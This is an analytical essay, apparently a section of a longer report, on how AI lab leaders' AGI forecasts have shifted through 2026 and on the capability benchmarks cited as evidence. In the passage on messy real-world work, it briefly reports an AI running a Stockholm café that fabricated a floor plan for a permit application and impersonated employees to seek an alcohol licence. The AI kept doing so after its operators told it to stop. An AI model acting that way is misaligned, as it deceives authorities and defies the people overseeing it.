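Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that Musk had moved his forecast earlier. That is right if Musk used "superintelligence" in 2023 to mean AI smarter than any one person. If he meant AI smarter than everyone combined, his new date of April 2029 was within his earlier range, and his forecast had hardly changed.

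According to the list that jessicata compiled, Musk again spoke of digital superintelligence in 2025, this time defining it as "smarter than any human at anything". He said it might arrive that year, and "if it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure". Because he said "for sure", the forecast will be hard to defend if 2026 ends without it. The definition is also harder to meet than the 2024 one, since it excludes an AI that is smarter overall than every individual but still worse than a specialist at something.

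At Davos in January 2026, Musk said AGI could arrive as early as that year (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*). In June he returned to the larger target, writing on X that AI would likely surpass the sum of human intelligence within four or five years (Ratnam, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity*). He gave his latest forecast in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July, saying, "I think AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" (quoted in Nairametrics, 2026, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years*).

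| Statement | Event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Superintelligence, undefined | 2028 or 2029 |
| March 2024 | Smarter than any single human | 2025 |
| March 2024 | Smarter than all humans combined | By 2029 |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025, or by April 2026 |
| April 2024 | More capable than all humans | By April 2029 |
| 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | By the end of 2026 |
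| January 2026 | AGI | 2026 at the earliest |
| June 2026 | Beyond the sum of human intelligence | June 2030 to June 2031 |
| July 2026 | Beyond the sum of human intelligence | About July 2031 |

By December 2026, the deadlines had passed for the 2024 forecasts that compared AI with a single human, and AI Forecast Ledger grades the end-of-2025 date as missed. The "for sure" forecast expires on 31 December. The forecasts that compared AI with all of humanity are still open.

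Musk made at least two of these forecasts in passing on social media. His March 2024 post responded to a clip from Joe Rogan's podcast, according to an Inquirer article, *Elon Musk* (2024), and his June 2026 post replied to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He may not have worked out the figures carefully, so small differences between the posts probably mean little.

### What a drift of 1 looks like

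Between April 2024 and July 2026, Musk's date for AI that surpasses all humans moved from April 2029 to July 2031. The date moved by 27 months in 27 months, so the drift is 1. If he had kept to April 2029, he would have told The Economist in July 2026 that the event was less than three years away.

A drift of 1 means the predicted arrival date moves one year later for every year that passes, so the date always stays equally far away. Legg's predicted date, in contrast, has barely moved.

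| Forecasts compared | Event | Date moved later by | Time between forecasts | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 and 2025 | Smarter than any human | 12 months | 9 to 21 months | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| April 2024 and June 2026 | Smarter than all humans | 20 months | 26 months | 0.8 |
| June 2026 and July 2026 | Smarter than all humans | 7 months | 1 month | 7 |
| April 2024 and July 2026 | Smarter than all humans | 27 months | 27 months | 1.0 |

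(The first row compares the end of 2025 with the end of 2026. It gives a range because jessicata's list records only the year of the 2025 remark. The June 2026 figures use the midpoint of "four or five years".)

The drift of 7 is an artefact of rounding. Musk said "four or five" in one month and "around five" in the next, but his expected date almost certainly hadn't moved by seven months. Rounding has less effect over the 27 months since April 2024, but the drift would still be 0.8 if "around five years" meant four and a half, and 1.2 if it meant five and a half. The true drift may also be above 1, because "within five years" set a limit in 2024 and his central date may have been earlier than April 2029.

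Musk's dates moved earlier or later depending on which of his statements are compared. Among those that use the word "superintelligence", the 2023 forecast had a midpoint around the end of 2028, and the 2025 forecast was the end of 2026 at the latest. That date moved about two years earlier in about two years, a drift of roughly −1. Among those that use the phrase "smarter than any human", the date moved a year later. The second comparison is better because the events are more alike, although the 2025 version is somewhat harder to achieve.

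Musk's constant forecast of around five years fits poorly with what he says about the pace of progress. He told The Economist that AI breakthroughs were sometimes announced several times a day, and that six months was "a long time" in the field. If AI has been advancing that fast toward a fixed point, that point should be more than two years closer than it was in April 2024. Either more progress was needed than he thought then, or he uses "around five years" to mean "fairly soon".

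The target is too vague to settle this, because nobody knows how to add up human intelligence. It could mean the total amount of thinking AI does, in which case the number of chips matters as much as the quality of the models. Musk seemed to have something else in mind when he added that AI would do everything better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps". Jephte Ioudom, who runs a data consultancy, told Nairametrics that human brains are complex and no two are alike. That objection is a reason to think humanity as a whole is much harder to surpass than any one person, but Ioudom gave no estimate of how much longer it would take.

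### Meta's disagreements

In June 2025 Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reorganized the company's AI division as Meta Superintelligence Labs (Bloomberg, 2025). The name includes a goal but no date for reaching it. The goal is distant if Zuckerberg defines superintelligence as Suleyman did in the same Bloomberg interview, as a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at every task.

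Zuckerberg did give a date for a much smaller milestone. In 2025 he guessed that AI would write most of the code for certain Meta projects, apparently its internal coding agents, "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months", and said he didn't mean autocomplete. The 18 months end between mid-2026 and mid-2027, depending on when in 2025 he spoke. Meta could reach this milestone and still be far from superintelligence, because people could continue to plan the work.

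On 2 July 2026 Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as he expected, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected*. Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations* covers the same meeting but reports that Meta's own push into agents had not accelerated as planned and that the company's restructuring had not gone smoothly. An industry-wide delay in agents would also count against other labs' short AGI forecasts, but a delay caused by a messy reorganization at Meta would be little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

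Other leaders drew the opposite conclusion from agents at about the same time. Hassabis had cited them in May as a reason for growing confidence in a date around 2030, and Amodei later wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Their statements make the explanation based on Meta's own troubles more plausible, though both men also have an interest in promoting their labs.

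Zuckerberg's remark revised his forecast without giving a date, so its drift can't be calculated. It shows only that he expected some level of agent performance later than he had before. He doesn't seem to have expected a long delay, since he said the benefits might emerge in three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. That window was still open in December. Meta was also planning to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

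Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has held both at Meta and since leaving that language models, the industry's main approach, will not reach human-level intelligence. His forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is a separate claim, which AI Forecast Ledger lists as "a decade out" and still pending. Either claim could be right and the other wrong, because researchers could find another method sooner, or language models could reach human level in about a decade.

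LeCun's claim about method is hard to score because it has no deadline. A language model that reached human level would refute it, but no number of failures could confirm it. Current agents also combine a language model with tools, written notes and training by trial and error, so if a successor reached human level, LeCun's critics and supporters could disagree about whether it counted as a language model. Hassabis's view is closer to LeCun's than one would expect from their dates, since in late 2025 he too thought AGI would probably need one or two big breakthroughs beyond scaling up existing models. They differ more on whether such advances can build on present systems or have to replace them.

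Meta had no single forecast in 2025. Its chief executive, Zuckerberg, had named a division after superintelligence, while its chief scientist, LeCun, doubted that the industry's main method could reach even human level. Meta's spending reflects Zuckerberg's view more than LeCun's because Zuckerberg controls the budget.

### Suleyman's 12 to 18 months

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now runs Microsoft AI. In a Financial Times interview, he predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that most tasks done by people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, would be "fully automated" in 12 to 18 months (The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* has the full quotation).

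Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) dates the interview to 12 February 2026, so the deadline falls between 12 February and 12 August 2027. The forecast was still open in December 2026. The quotation spread again in May 2026, and a reader who took that coverage for a new forecast would have set the deadline three months too late. A University of Technology Sydney commentary published on 22 May correctly put the deadline 9 to 15 months away (UTS, 2026).

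Angelo's headline has *all* white-collar work automated in 18 months, but Suleyman said "most" and gave a range of 12 to 18 months. The larger ambiguity is in Suleyman's own words. Faster, Please!'s *AI's superintelligence gamble* raises the question of whether he meant that AI would be able to do most of these tasks or that businesses across the rich economies would actually be using it to do them. "Human-level performance" suggests the first and "fully automated" the second. If in August 2027 AI could do 70 of every 100 tasks in an accountant's office, but firms used it for only 15, the forecast would be right on the first reading and badly wrong on the second.

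Suleyman's evidence fits the first reading better. He cited the exponential growth of computing power and expected models to code better than most human coders. Angelo's counter-evidence mostly concerns the second reading. Lawyers, accountants and auditors were still experimenting with AI on limited tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity, according to a 2025 Thomson Reuters report. Software developers in a METR study took about 20 percent longer when they used AI. Both findings concern earlier tools, so they are better evidence of how far adoption had to go at the start of 2026 than of what models will be able to do in 2027.

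Even on the second reading, this forecast describes something short of AGI. It covers only professional work at a computer, and not all of that. It requires human-level performance, whereas OpenAI's Charter requires systems to outperform people. It also doesn't require a system to decide what work needs doing or, as Hassabis's definition does, to learn on the job. Suleyman's definition of superintelligence is far more demanding than any of these, so the 2027 deadline is not Microsoft's date for superintelligence.

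In 2025 he had made a forecast that sounds more ambitious, included in jessicata's list. He said AI would be able to act "over infinitely long time horizons" and that "we basically have that by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2026. Nobody could confirm the literal claim, since every test ends. If he meant that agents would work for days without losing track of the task, someone could test that once he specified how many days and how often they must succeed.

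On 8 June 2026 Suleyman clarified the February forecast on a podcast from The Verge. He said that he had been talking about "tasks" and had never predicted that jobs would disappear. TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning* quotes his examples, which were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. He did say "tasks" in February, but he was then describing most of what a lawyer or accountant does at a computer, and the June examples make the forecast sound easier to fulfil.

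The distinction between automating tasks and automating jobs also protects jobs less than he implied. If AI takes over tasks that fill 60 percent of the hours in an office of ten accountants, four can do the remaining work. All ten keep their jobs at the same hours only if the office takes on two and a half times as much business. That could happen, since cheaper accounting may attract more customers, but it doesn't follow from automating tasks instead of jobs.

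Employment may still respond slowly. Altman said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and that his "intuitions were just off", according to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026). He was talking about jobs, so his admission doesn't show that models were less capable than he expected.

On the same podcast, Suleyman said that AI would automate more and more tasks, occupations and everything else people do, though people could argue over whether this would take a few years, a decade or 20 years. Swiss IT Magazine's *Microsofts KI-Chef* gives the passage in German. The 20-year end of this range falls in June 2046, but the range covers whole occupations as well as office tasks, so it belongs in a separate series from the February forecast. He gave no new date for office tasks alone, so the latest date in the February forecast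 is still August 2027.

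## The capability milestones cited as evidence

When lab leaders give evidence for their dates, they mostly cite models' test scores or how much of the lab's own research models now carry out. Outsiders can check some of this evidence, but each measure covers a fairly narrow kind of work, so a forecaster still has to argue that the results support a forecast of human-level AI.

### Task length

Pachocki, Amodei and Anthropic have all cited the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, which measures AI capabilities, publishes the standard figures. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster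 since 2024.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.
2. Each model attempts each task six times with a set of tools, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
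3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on the curve for that model, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and only 27 minutes at 80 percent. They imply a *β* of about 0.6. The model would then complete 43 percent of eight-hour tasks and 22 percent of tasks that take a 40-hour week, yet fail one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes. At 99 percent success, the same curve gives a task length of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which it could measure only with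 many more very short tasks, so nobody should take the seven seconds literally. But a long 50% horizon is clearly compatible with poor reliability on short work.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs this distinction by describing METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as how long the model "could work".

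METR (2026) published estimates in January after moving 14 of its 33 models to a larger set of tasks. In these estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, which is four doublings in about 14 months, or one every three and a half months. The true rate could be faster because 16 hours is a lower bound, but METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with its present tasks.

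Anthropic writes that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to roughly four, and illustrates this with three of its own models. It gives horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. Taken alone, these figures show growth slowing from about 22-fold in the first year to 8-fold in the second. If METR's figure of 60 minutes for Sonnet 3.7 is used instead, growth still slows, from 15-fold to 12-fold. The acceleration appears only in comparison with the years before 2024.

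The "about five hours" Pachocki gave in October 2025 doesn't match METR's figures either. METR gave GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the longest horizon it had measured was still under five hours when it tested Opus 4.5 later that year. Pachocki may have had an unreleased model or a different test in mind. METR's lower figure is therefore the better starting point for checking OpenAI's March 2028 goal against METR's trend. With a doubling time of four months, it puts any given task length about four and a half months later than Pachocki's figure does.

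### Scores that reach the ceiling

Some milestones are pass-or-fail thresholds. The clearest example in mathematics is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI. When Epoch added Tier 4, its most difficult set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors in the collection and cut the tier to 43 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of those. OpenAI included the result in its launch materials, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

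A jump from 5 to 98 percent in 14 months can come from steady progress rather than a sudden leap in ability. If the problems in a set are all about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from solving almost none of them to solving almost all. Once the score is near 100 percent, the test can no longer measure progress. It also leaves out part of a researcher's job, finding worthwhile questions that can be answered, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems had already done that.

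ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning. An agent enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. When its developer, ARC Prize, released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. Six months later, Business Standard reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard version and 99.9 percent on a version using OpenAI's own way of managing context.

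The difference comes from memory. ARC Prize deletes the model's reasoning after every move in its standard version, so that it can compare companies' models under the same conditions. With OpenAI's context management, Astra keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, as a person remembers what she just tried. In that setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

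Both scores are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing models, and the higher one is probably closer to what a customer gets, since few customers would want the model to discard its reasoning after every step. But a forecaster has to use the same test conditions throughout. A chart that placed another model's standard score beside Astra's 99.9 percent would overstate progress by 37 points because of the difference in test conditions.

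OpenAI published these results at the launch where Brockman suggested that AGI might have arrived. ARC Prize replied that they were not proof of AGI, because the test environments are closed and governed by rules in a way the real world isn't. Astra's scores on tests closer to office work support that caution. Besides the 41 percent on automating workflows, it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks.

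### Research carried out by AI

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI devised and that Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

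Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges limits, including that AI is judging AI-generated work and that there is no standard method other labs could follow. A model that overrated its own independence would inflate the index. If its successor overrated itself by more, the index would rise even if the work hadn't changed.

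Two points are also too few to extrapolate from. If the share keeps rising by about 25 points every six months, Claude will lead 90 percent of the work around December 2027. If the share instead follows an S-curve through the same two points, Claude will reach 90 percent early in 2027. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, not Anthropic, that has Claude leading the work by mid-2027 and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year.

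The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. For most of 2026, Anthropic's published evidence on speed was more modest and did not show a sustained doubling. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic's combined benchmark index rose by about six months' worth of progress in three months. But in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded in July for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin pointed out that progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, although staff were by then using Mythos in their research. He thought the jump more likely happened because Mythos was a much larger model. In the autumn, Anthropic's own documents reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times (the Opus 5.5 system card) and then 1.7 times (Haiku 5.5).

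Outside researchers have since reported a higher figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought the true acceleration in capabilities on well-specified tasks in general could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

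This weakens Wiblin's explanation. As thezvi notes, the scores of public models alone still fit a single jump at Mythos. But METR's figures include several unreleased models, whose scores kept rising at the faster rate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration.

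But the new estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to verify. It also said that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

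Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model gave much larger figures, rating themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate such effects.

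Even if the staff were right, the company's progress would not speed up 12-fold. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organization, gives the overall gain when AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With *s* at 12 and an overall speed-up of 1.9, *p* is about 52 percent. Even if AI did that half of the work instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to about 2.1. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to take over more of the other half, which might include reviewing code, waiting for experiments and choosing what to try. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

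### School and degree levels

Test results give some support to Amodei's more familiar comparison of models with high-school students, then college students, then PhDs. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and other people can't, even with a search engine. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on it in 2023. OpenAI's o1 answered 70 percent correctly in the autumn of 2024, about as well as the experts.

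School levels are a weak scale for forecasting, though. Nobody has shown that the distance from college to a PhD equals the distance from high school to college, so steady progress so far is not enough to predict when AI will reach the next level. No degree ranks above a doctorate either, so the scale can't measure progress from typical PhD work to the Nobel-level work in Amodei's definition.

An employer can also infer more about a person from a degree than about a model from a test score at the same level. The employer can assume that a physicist with a doctorate will remember a colleague's name tomorrow and can count the lines in a diagram. In late 2025, when models had been answering doctoral-level questions for a year, Legg still found that they struggled with such diagrams.

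METR's measure shows how far apart the two scales can be. A doctorate takes perhaps four years, or 8,000 working hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released after o1 had matched the experts on GPQA, had a time horizon of one hour on METR's measure. Reaching 8,000 hours from there would take 13 doublings, or more than four years if each doubling took four months.

### Which milestone supports which forecast

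| Milestone | Who cites it, and for what | Level when cited | Latest level | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks | Pachocki, October 2025: automated AI researcher by March 2028 | About five hours | At least 16 hours on METR's tasks | Whether his figure is comparable with METR's |
| METR's time horizon | Amodei, January 2026: powerful AI perhaps one to two years away | About four hours | At least 16 hours | Reliable performance; messy work |
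| METR's time horizon | Anthropic, June 2026: week-long tasks possible in 2027 | At least 16 hours | The same; the tasks run out | Work outside software and research |
| School and degree levels | Amodei, early 2026: even odds of powerful AI within one to three years | PhD and professional | No agreed measure | Anything above a PhD; everyday abilities |
| Progress of agents | Hassabis, May 2026: AGI around 2030 | No figure given | No figure given | The abilities he lists as missing |
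| FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI, at Astra's launch: no date attached | 97.6 percent | Saturated | Choosing the problem |
| ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI, at Astra's launch: no date attached | 62.7 or 99.9 percent | The same | Settings without fixed rules |
| Research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, September 2026: approach of AI that builds its successor, no date | 26 percent | 26 percent (August) | Speed and quality of the research |
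| The same index (commentator) | Todd: research plausibly near full automation by end of 2027 | 26 percent | 26 percent (August) | Whether two points make a trend |
| AI-run businesses (commentator) | Wiblin, July 2026: reason to expect AGI later | Losing money | Losing money (July) | Rate of improvement |

The labs have not tied their newest and most impressive results, on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, to any forecast date. OpenAI offered them as evidence of what Astra can do now. Task length is the only milestone in the table that is measured in a unit suited to extrapolation and that a lab extrapolates.

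### From a milestone to a date

To get from any of these milestones to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to accept three premises:

1. The trend in the measure will continue.
2. The measure stands for real work.
3. The abilities it leaves out will arrive on the same schedule.

If the task-length horizon is 16 hours in April 2026 and keeps doubling every *D* months, it will reach *L* hours after *D* × log₂(*L*/16) months. The table applies this formula to a working week of 40 hours, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. The 80 percent columns assume that the gap between the horizons at the two success rates stays as wide as it was for Opus 4.5.

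| Length of task | 50% success, doubling every 4 months | 50% success, every 7 months | 80% success, every 4 months | 80% success, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | September 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| Month | June 2027 | April 2028 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Year | August 2028 | May 2030 | October 2029 | May 2032 |

Two people who accept the same data and the same exponential trend can therefore differ by almost four years on when AI will complete year-long tasks. The earliest date in the table has already passed, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether models met it.

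METR found that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates without limit, and it has seen no sign of slowing. In November it found no evidence that Anthropic would face a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Wiblin recalls that people repeatedly predicted AI progress was about to stall and were wrong each time.

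However, an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to bend. Small differences in early data therefore give very different ceilings, which is why METR doesn't fit S-curves. *When AI builds itself* includes a scenario in which progress stalls because of diminishing returns or a shortage of chips and energy, though Anthropic thinks it unlikely. Wiblin gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. The computing power available for AI has been tripling every year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20 percent a year. AI companies have made up part of the difference by taking chips that would have gone into phones and games consoles, and by about 2030 there won't be many left to take. This is a strong reason to doubt that today's rate will last well into the 2030s, though it has little bearing on a forecast for 2028.

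METR's tasks differ from most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also measured task length by how long people took, and those people were new to each project. Wiblin thinks that someone who knew the software well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. A 16-hour task would then take an experienced employee 1.6 hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, they would need another 13 months to handle tasks that take such an employee 16 hours.

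METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other tasks, including driving and operating a computer. Horizons in these domains were also growing exponentially, but their lengths differed widely, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If the horizon in a field is a thousand times shorter than in software, models are ten doublings behind there. Ten doublings take more than three years at four months each, or nearly six years at seven months each.

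Wiblin's July review has the best collection of evidence on messy work, from office tasks written by experienced professionals to real businesses.

| Test | What AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-defined office tasks from 44 professions | Best models beat people about 40 percent of the time in September 2025; by July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time |
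| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $1,000 at the end a year earlier, about $10,000 now; a good human player should exceed $60,000 |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as organizing an event | $2,000 raised for charity; an event that 23 people attended |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work with thousands of disorganized files | The best model completed everything in a task about 3 percent of the time |
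| Café in Stockholm | Manage staff, suppliers and permits | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Run a real shop | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

The results get worse as the work gets messier, though not every comparison is fair. People graded GDPval at first and AI graded it later. Some newer models earn less on Vending-Bench because their developers trained them not to use ruthless tactics. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, and the AI manager of the one in Stockholm did hire two baristas and get an electricity supplier. But it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When the operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

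Forecasts depend most on whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on clean work, and Wiblin found no test that could show this. Tests measure progress in different units, which makes rates of improvement hard to compare. On Vending-Bench, the final balance grew tenfold in a year, but profit grew 19-fold, from $500 to $9,500, and neither figure can be compared with a doubling of task length. If AI is improving at messy work as fast as at coding, but from a lower start, AGI will arrive a few years after the coding milestones. If it is improving more slowly at messy work, the coding milestones provide very little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

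Anthropic's partial reply is that AI research may be less messy than running a café. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. In one test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another project, agents looked for ways to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the researchers had defined, whereas two people working for about a week had closed 23 percent. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The evidence is good for research with a clear score but much weaker for other research.

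Wiblin describes a recent case that supports the premise that the remaining abilities will arrive on the same schedule. In October 2025, many people thought agents would remain unreliable until someone solved continual learning or found a major new design. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Opus 4.5. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, and the developers had simply used more data and computing power. Anthropic suggests that "research taste", the ability to judge which problems and results matter, may develop the same way.

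To test this, Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

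Another reason for doubt is that gains from training on tasks a computer can check may not carry over to work without quick feedback, such as running a small business. Wiblin found little public evidence on how far they do, and thinks the labs may know more than they publish. Amodei's confidence that the gains carry over depends on the same unpublished evidence.

A forecast of AGI also becomes less likely to come true with each separate ability AGI requires, because all of them must arrive by the forecast date. Suppose AGI needs four more abilities, as Hassabis's list of gaps might suggest, and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If they are independent, the chance of having all four by then is 41 percent. If one advance would bring all four, the chance stays at 80 percent. People who expect scaling to deliver all the abilities together are assuming they depend on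 one advance, often without saying so.

AI could also shorten the wait by doing the research that produces the missing abilities. Wiblin doubts that anyone can say by how much. If Anthropic replaced its entire staff with AI, it would still have a limited number of chips for experiments and training. He thinks research might go only twice as fast, or it might go 10 or 20 times as fast.

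## How forecast dates move when new models are released

If new models are the evidence behind lab leaders' dates, the dates should change when a model turns out better or worse than expected. A before-and-after test can check this:

1. Choose a release, and find the speaker's last forecast before it and first forecast after it, under the same definition of the event.
2. Work out how far the midpoint of the arrival range moved between the two.
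3. See whether the speaker gives the model as a reason.
4. See whether forecasters outside the lab moved in the same direction at about the same time.

If outside forecasters also changed their dates, the cause is less likely to be something inside the company, such as a funding round or a change of job. The time between the two forecasts also matters, because someone who repeats "five years" a year later has moved the predicted date one year later.

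### Lab leaders around five releases

The table applies the test to OpenAI's o1 and o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

| Release | Speaker and event | Before | After | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 demonstration, December 2024 | Hassabis, AGI | October 2024: a decade | January 2025: three to five years | 69 months earlier |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Anthropic, powerful AI | March 2025: late 2026 or early 2027 | September 2025: much the same | None |
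| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 together | Hassabis, AGI | June 2025: five to ten years | December 2025: five to ten years | 6 months later |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Amodei, powerful AI | January 2025: two to three years | Early 2026: one to two years, or one to three | 1 or 7 months later |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Amodei, powerful AI | Early 2026: one to two years, or one to three | June 2026: one to two years, if scaling laws hold | 4 months later or 2 months earlier |
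| Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, automated AI researcher | October 2025: March 2028 | September 2026: March 2028 | None |
| Astra, September 2026 | Hassabis, AGI | June 2026: 2030, plus or minus a year | October 2026: two to three years | About 14 months earlier |

o1 and o3 were the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), short AGI forecasts spread through the AI world after they appeared. It counts Hassabis's "three to five years" among them, but quotes nothing from him that gives the models as his reason. His earlier forecast of a "decade" is a reporter's paraphrase. He gave it a month after OpenAI released a preview of o1, so comparing the two forecasts can only test the effect of what came after that preview. By March 2025 he was back to five to ten years, which reversed 44 of the 69 months by which his forecast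 had moved earlier.

OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so it isn't clear which date to count as its release. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the demonstration's benchmark results were well beyond what people anticipated, but that the rollout was slow and underwhelming by comparison. Hassabis said "five to ten years" both before and after the April release.

Neither Altman nor Amodei made two comparable forecasts around the time of o1 and o3. In September 2024, Altman forecast when superintelligence would arrive, and in January 2025 he forecast when AGI would. Amodei gave only an earliest date in October 2024, then a range in January 2025.

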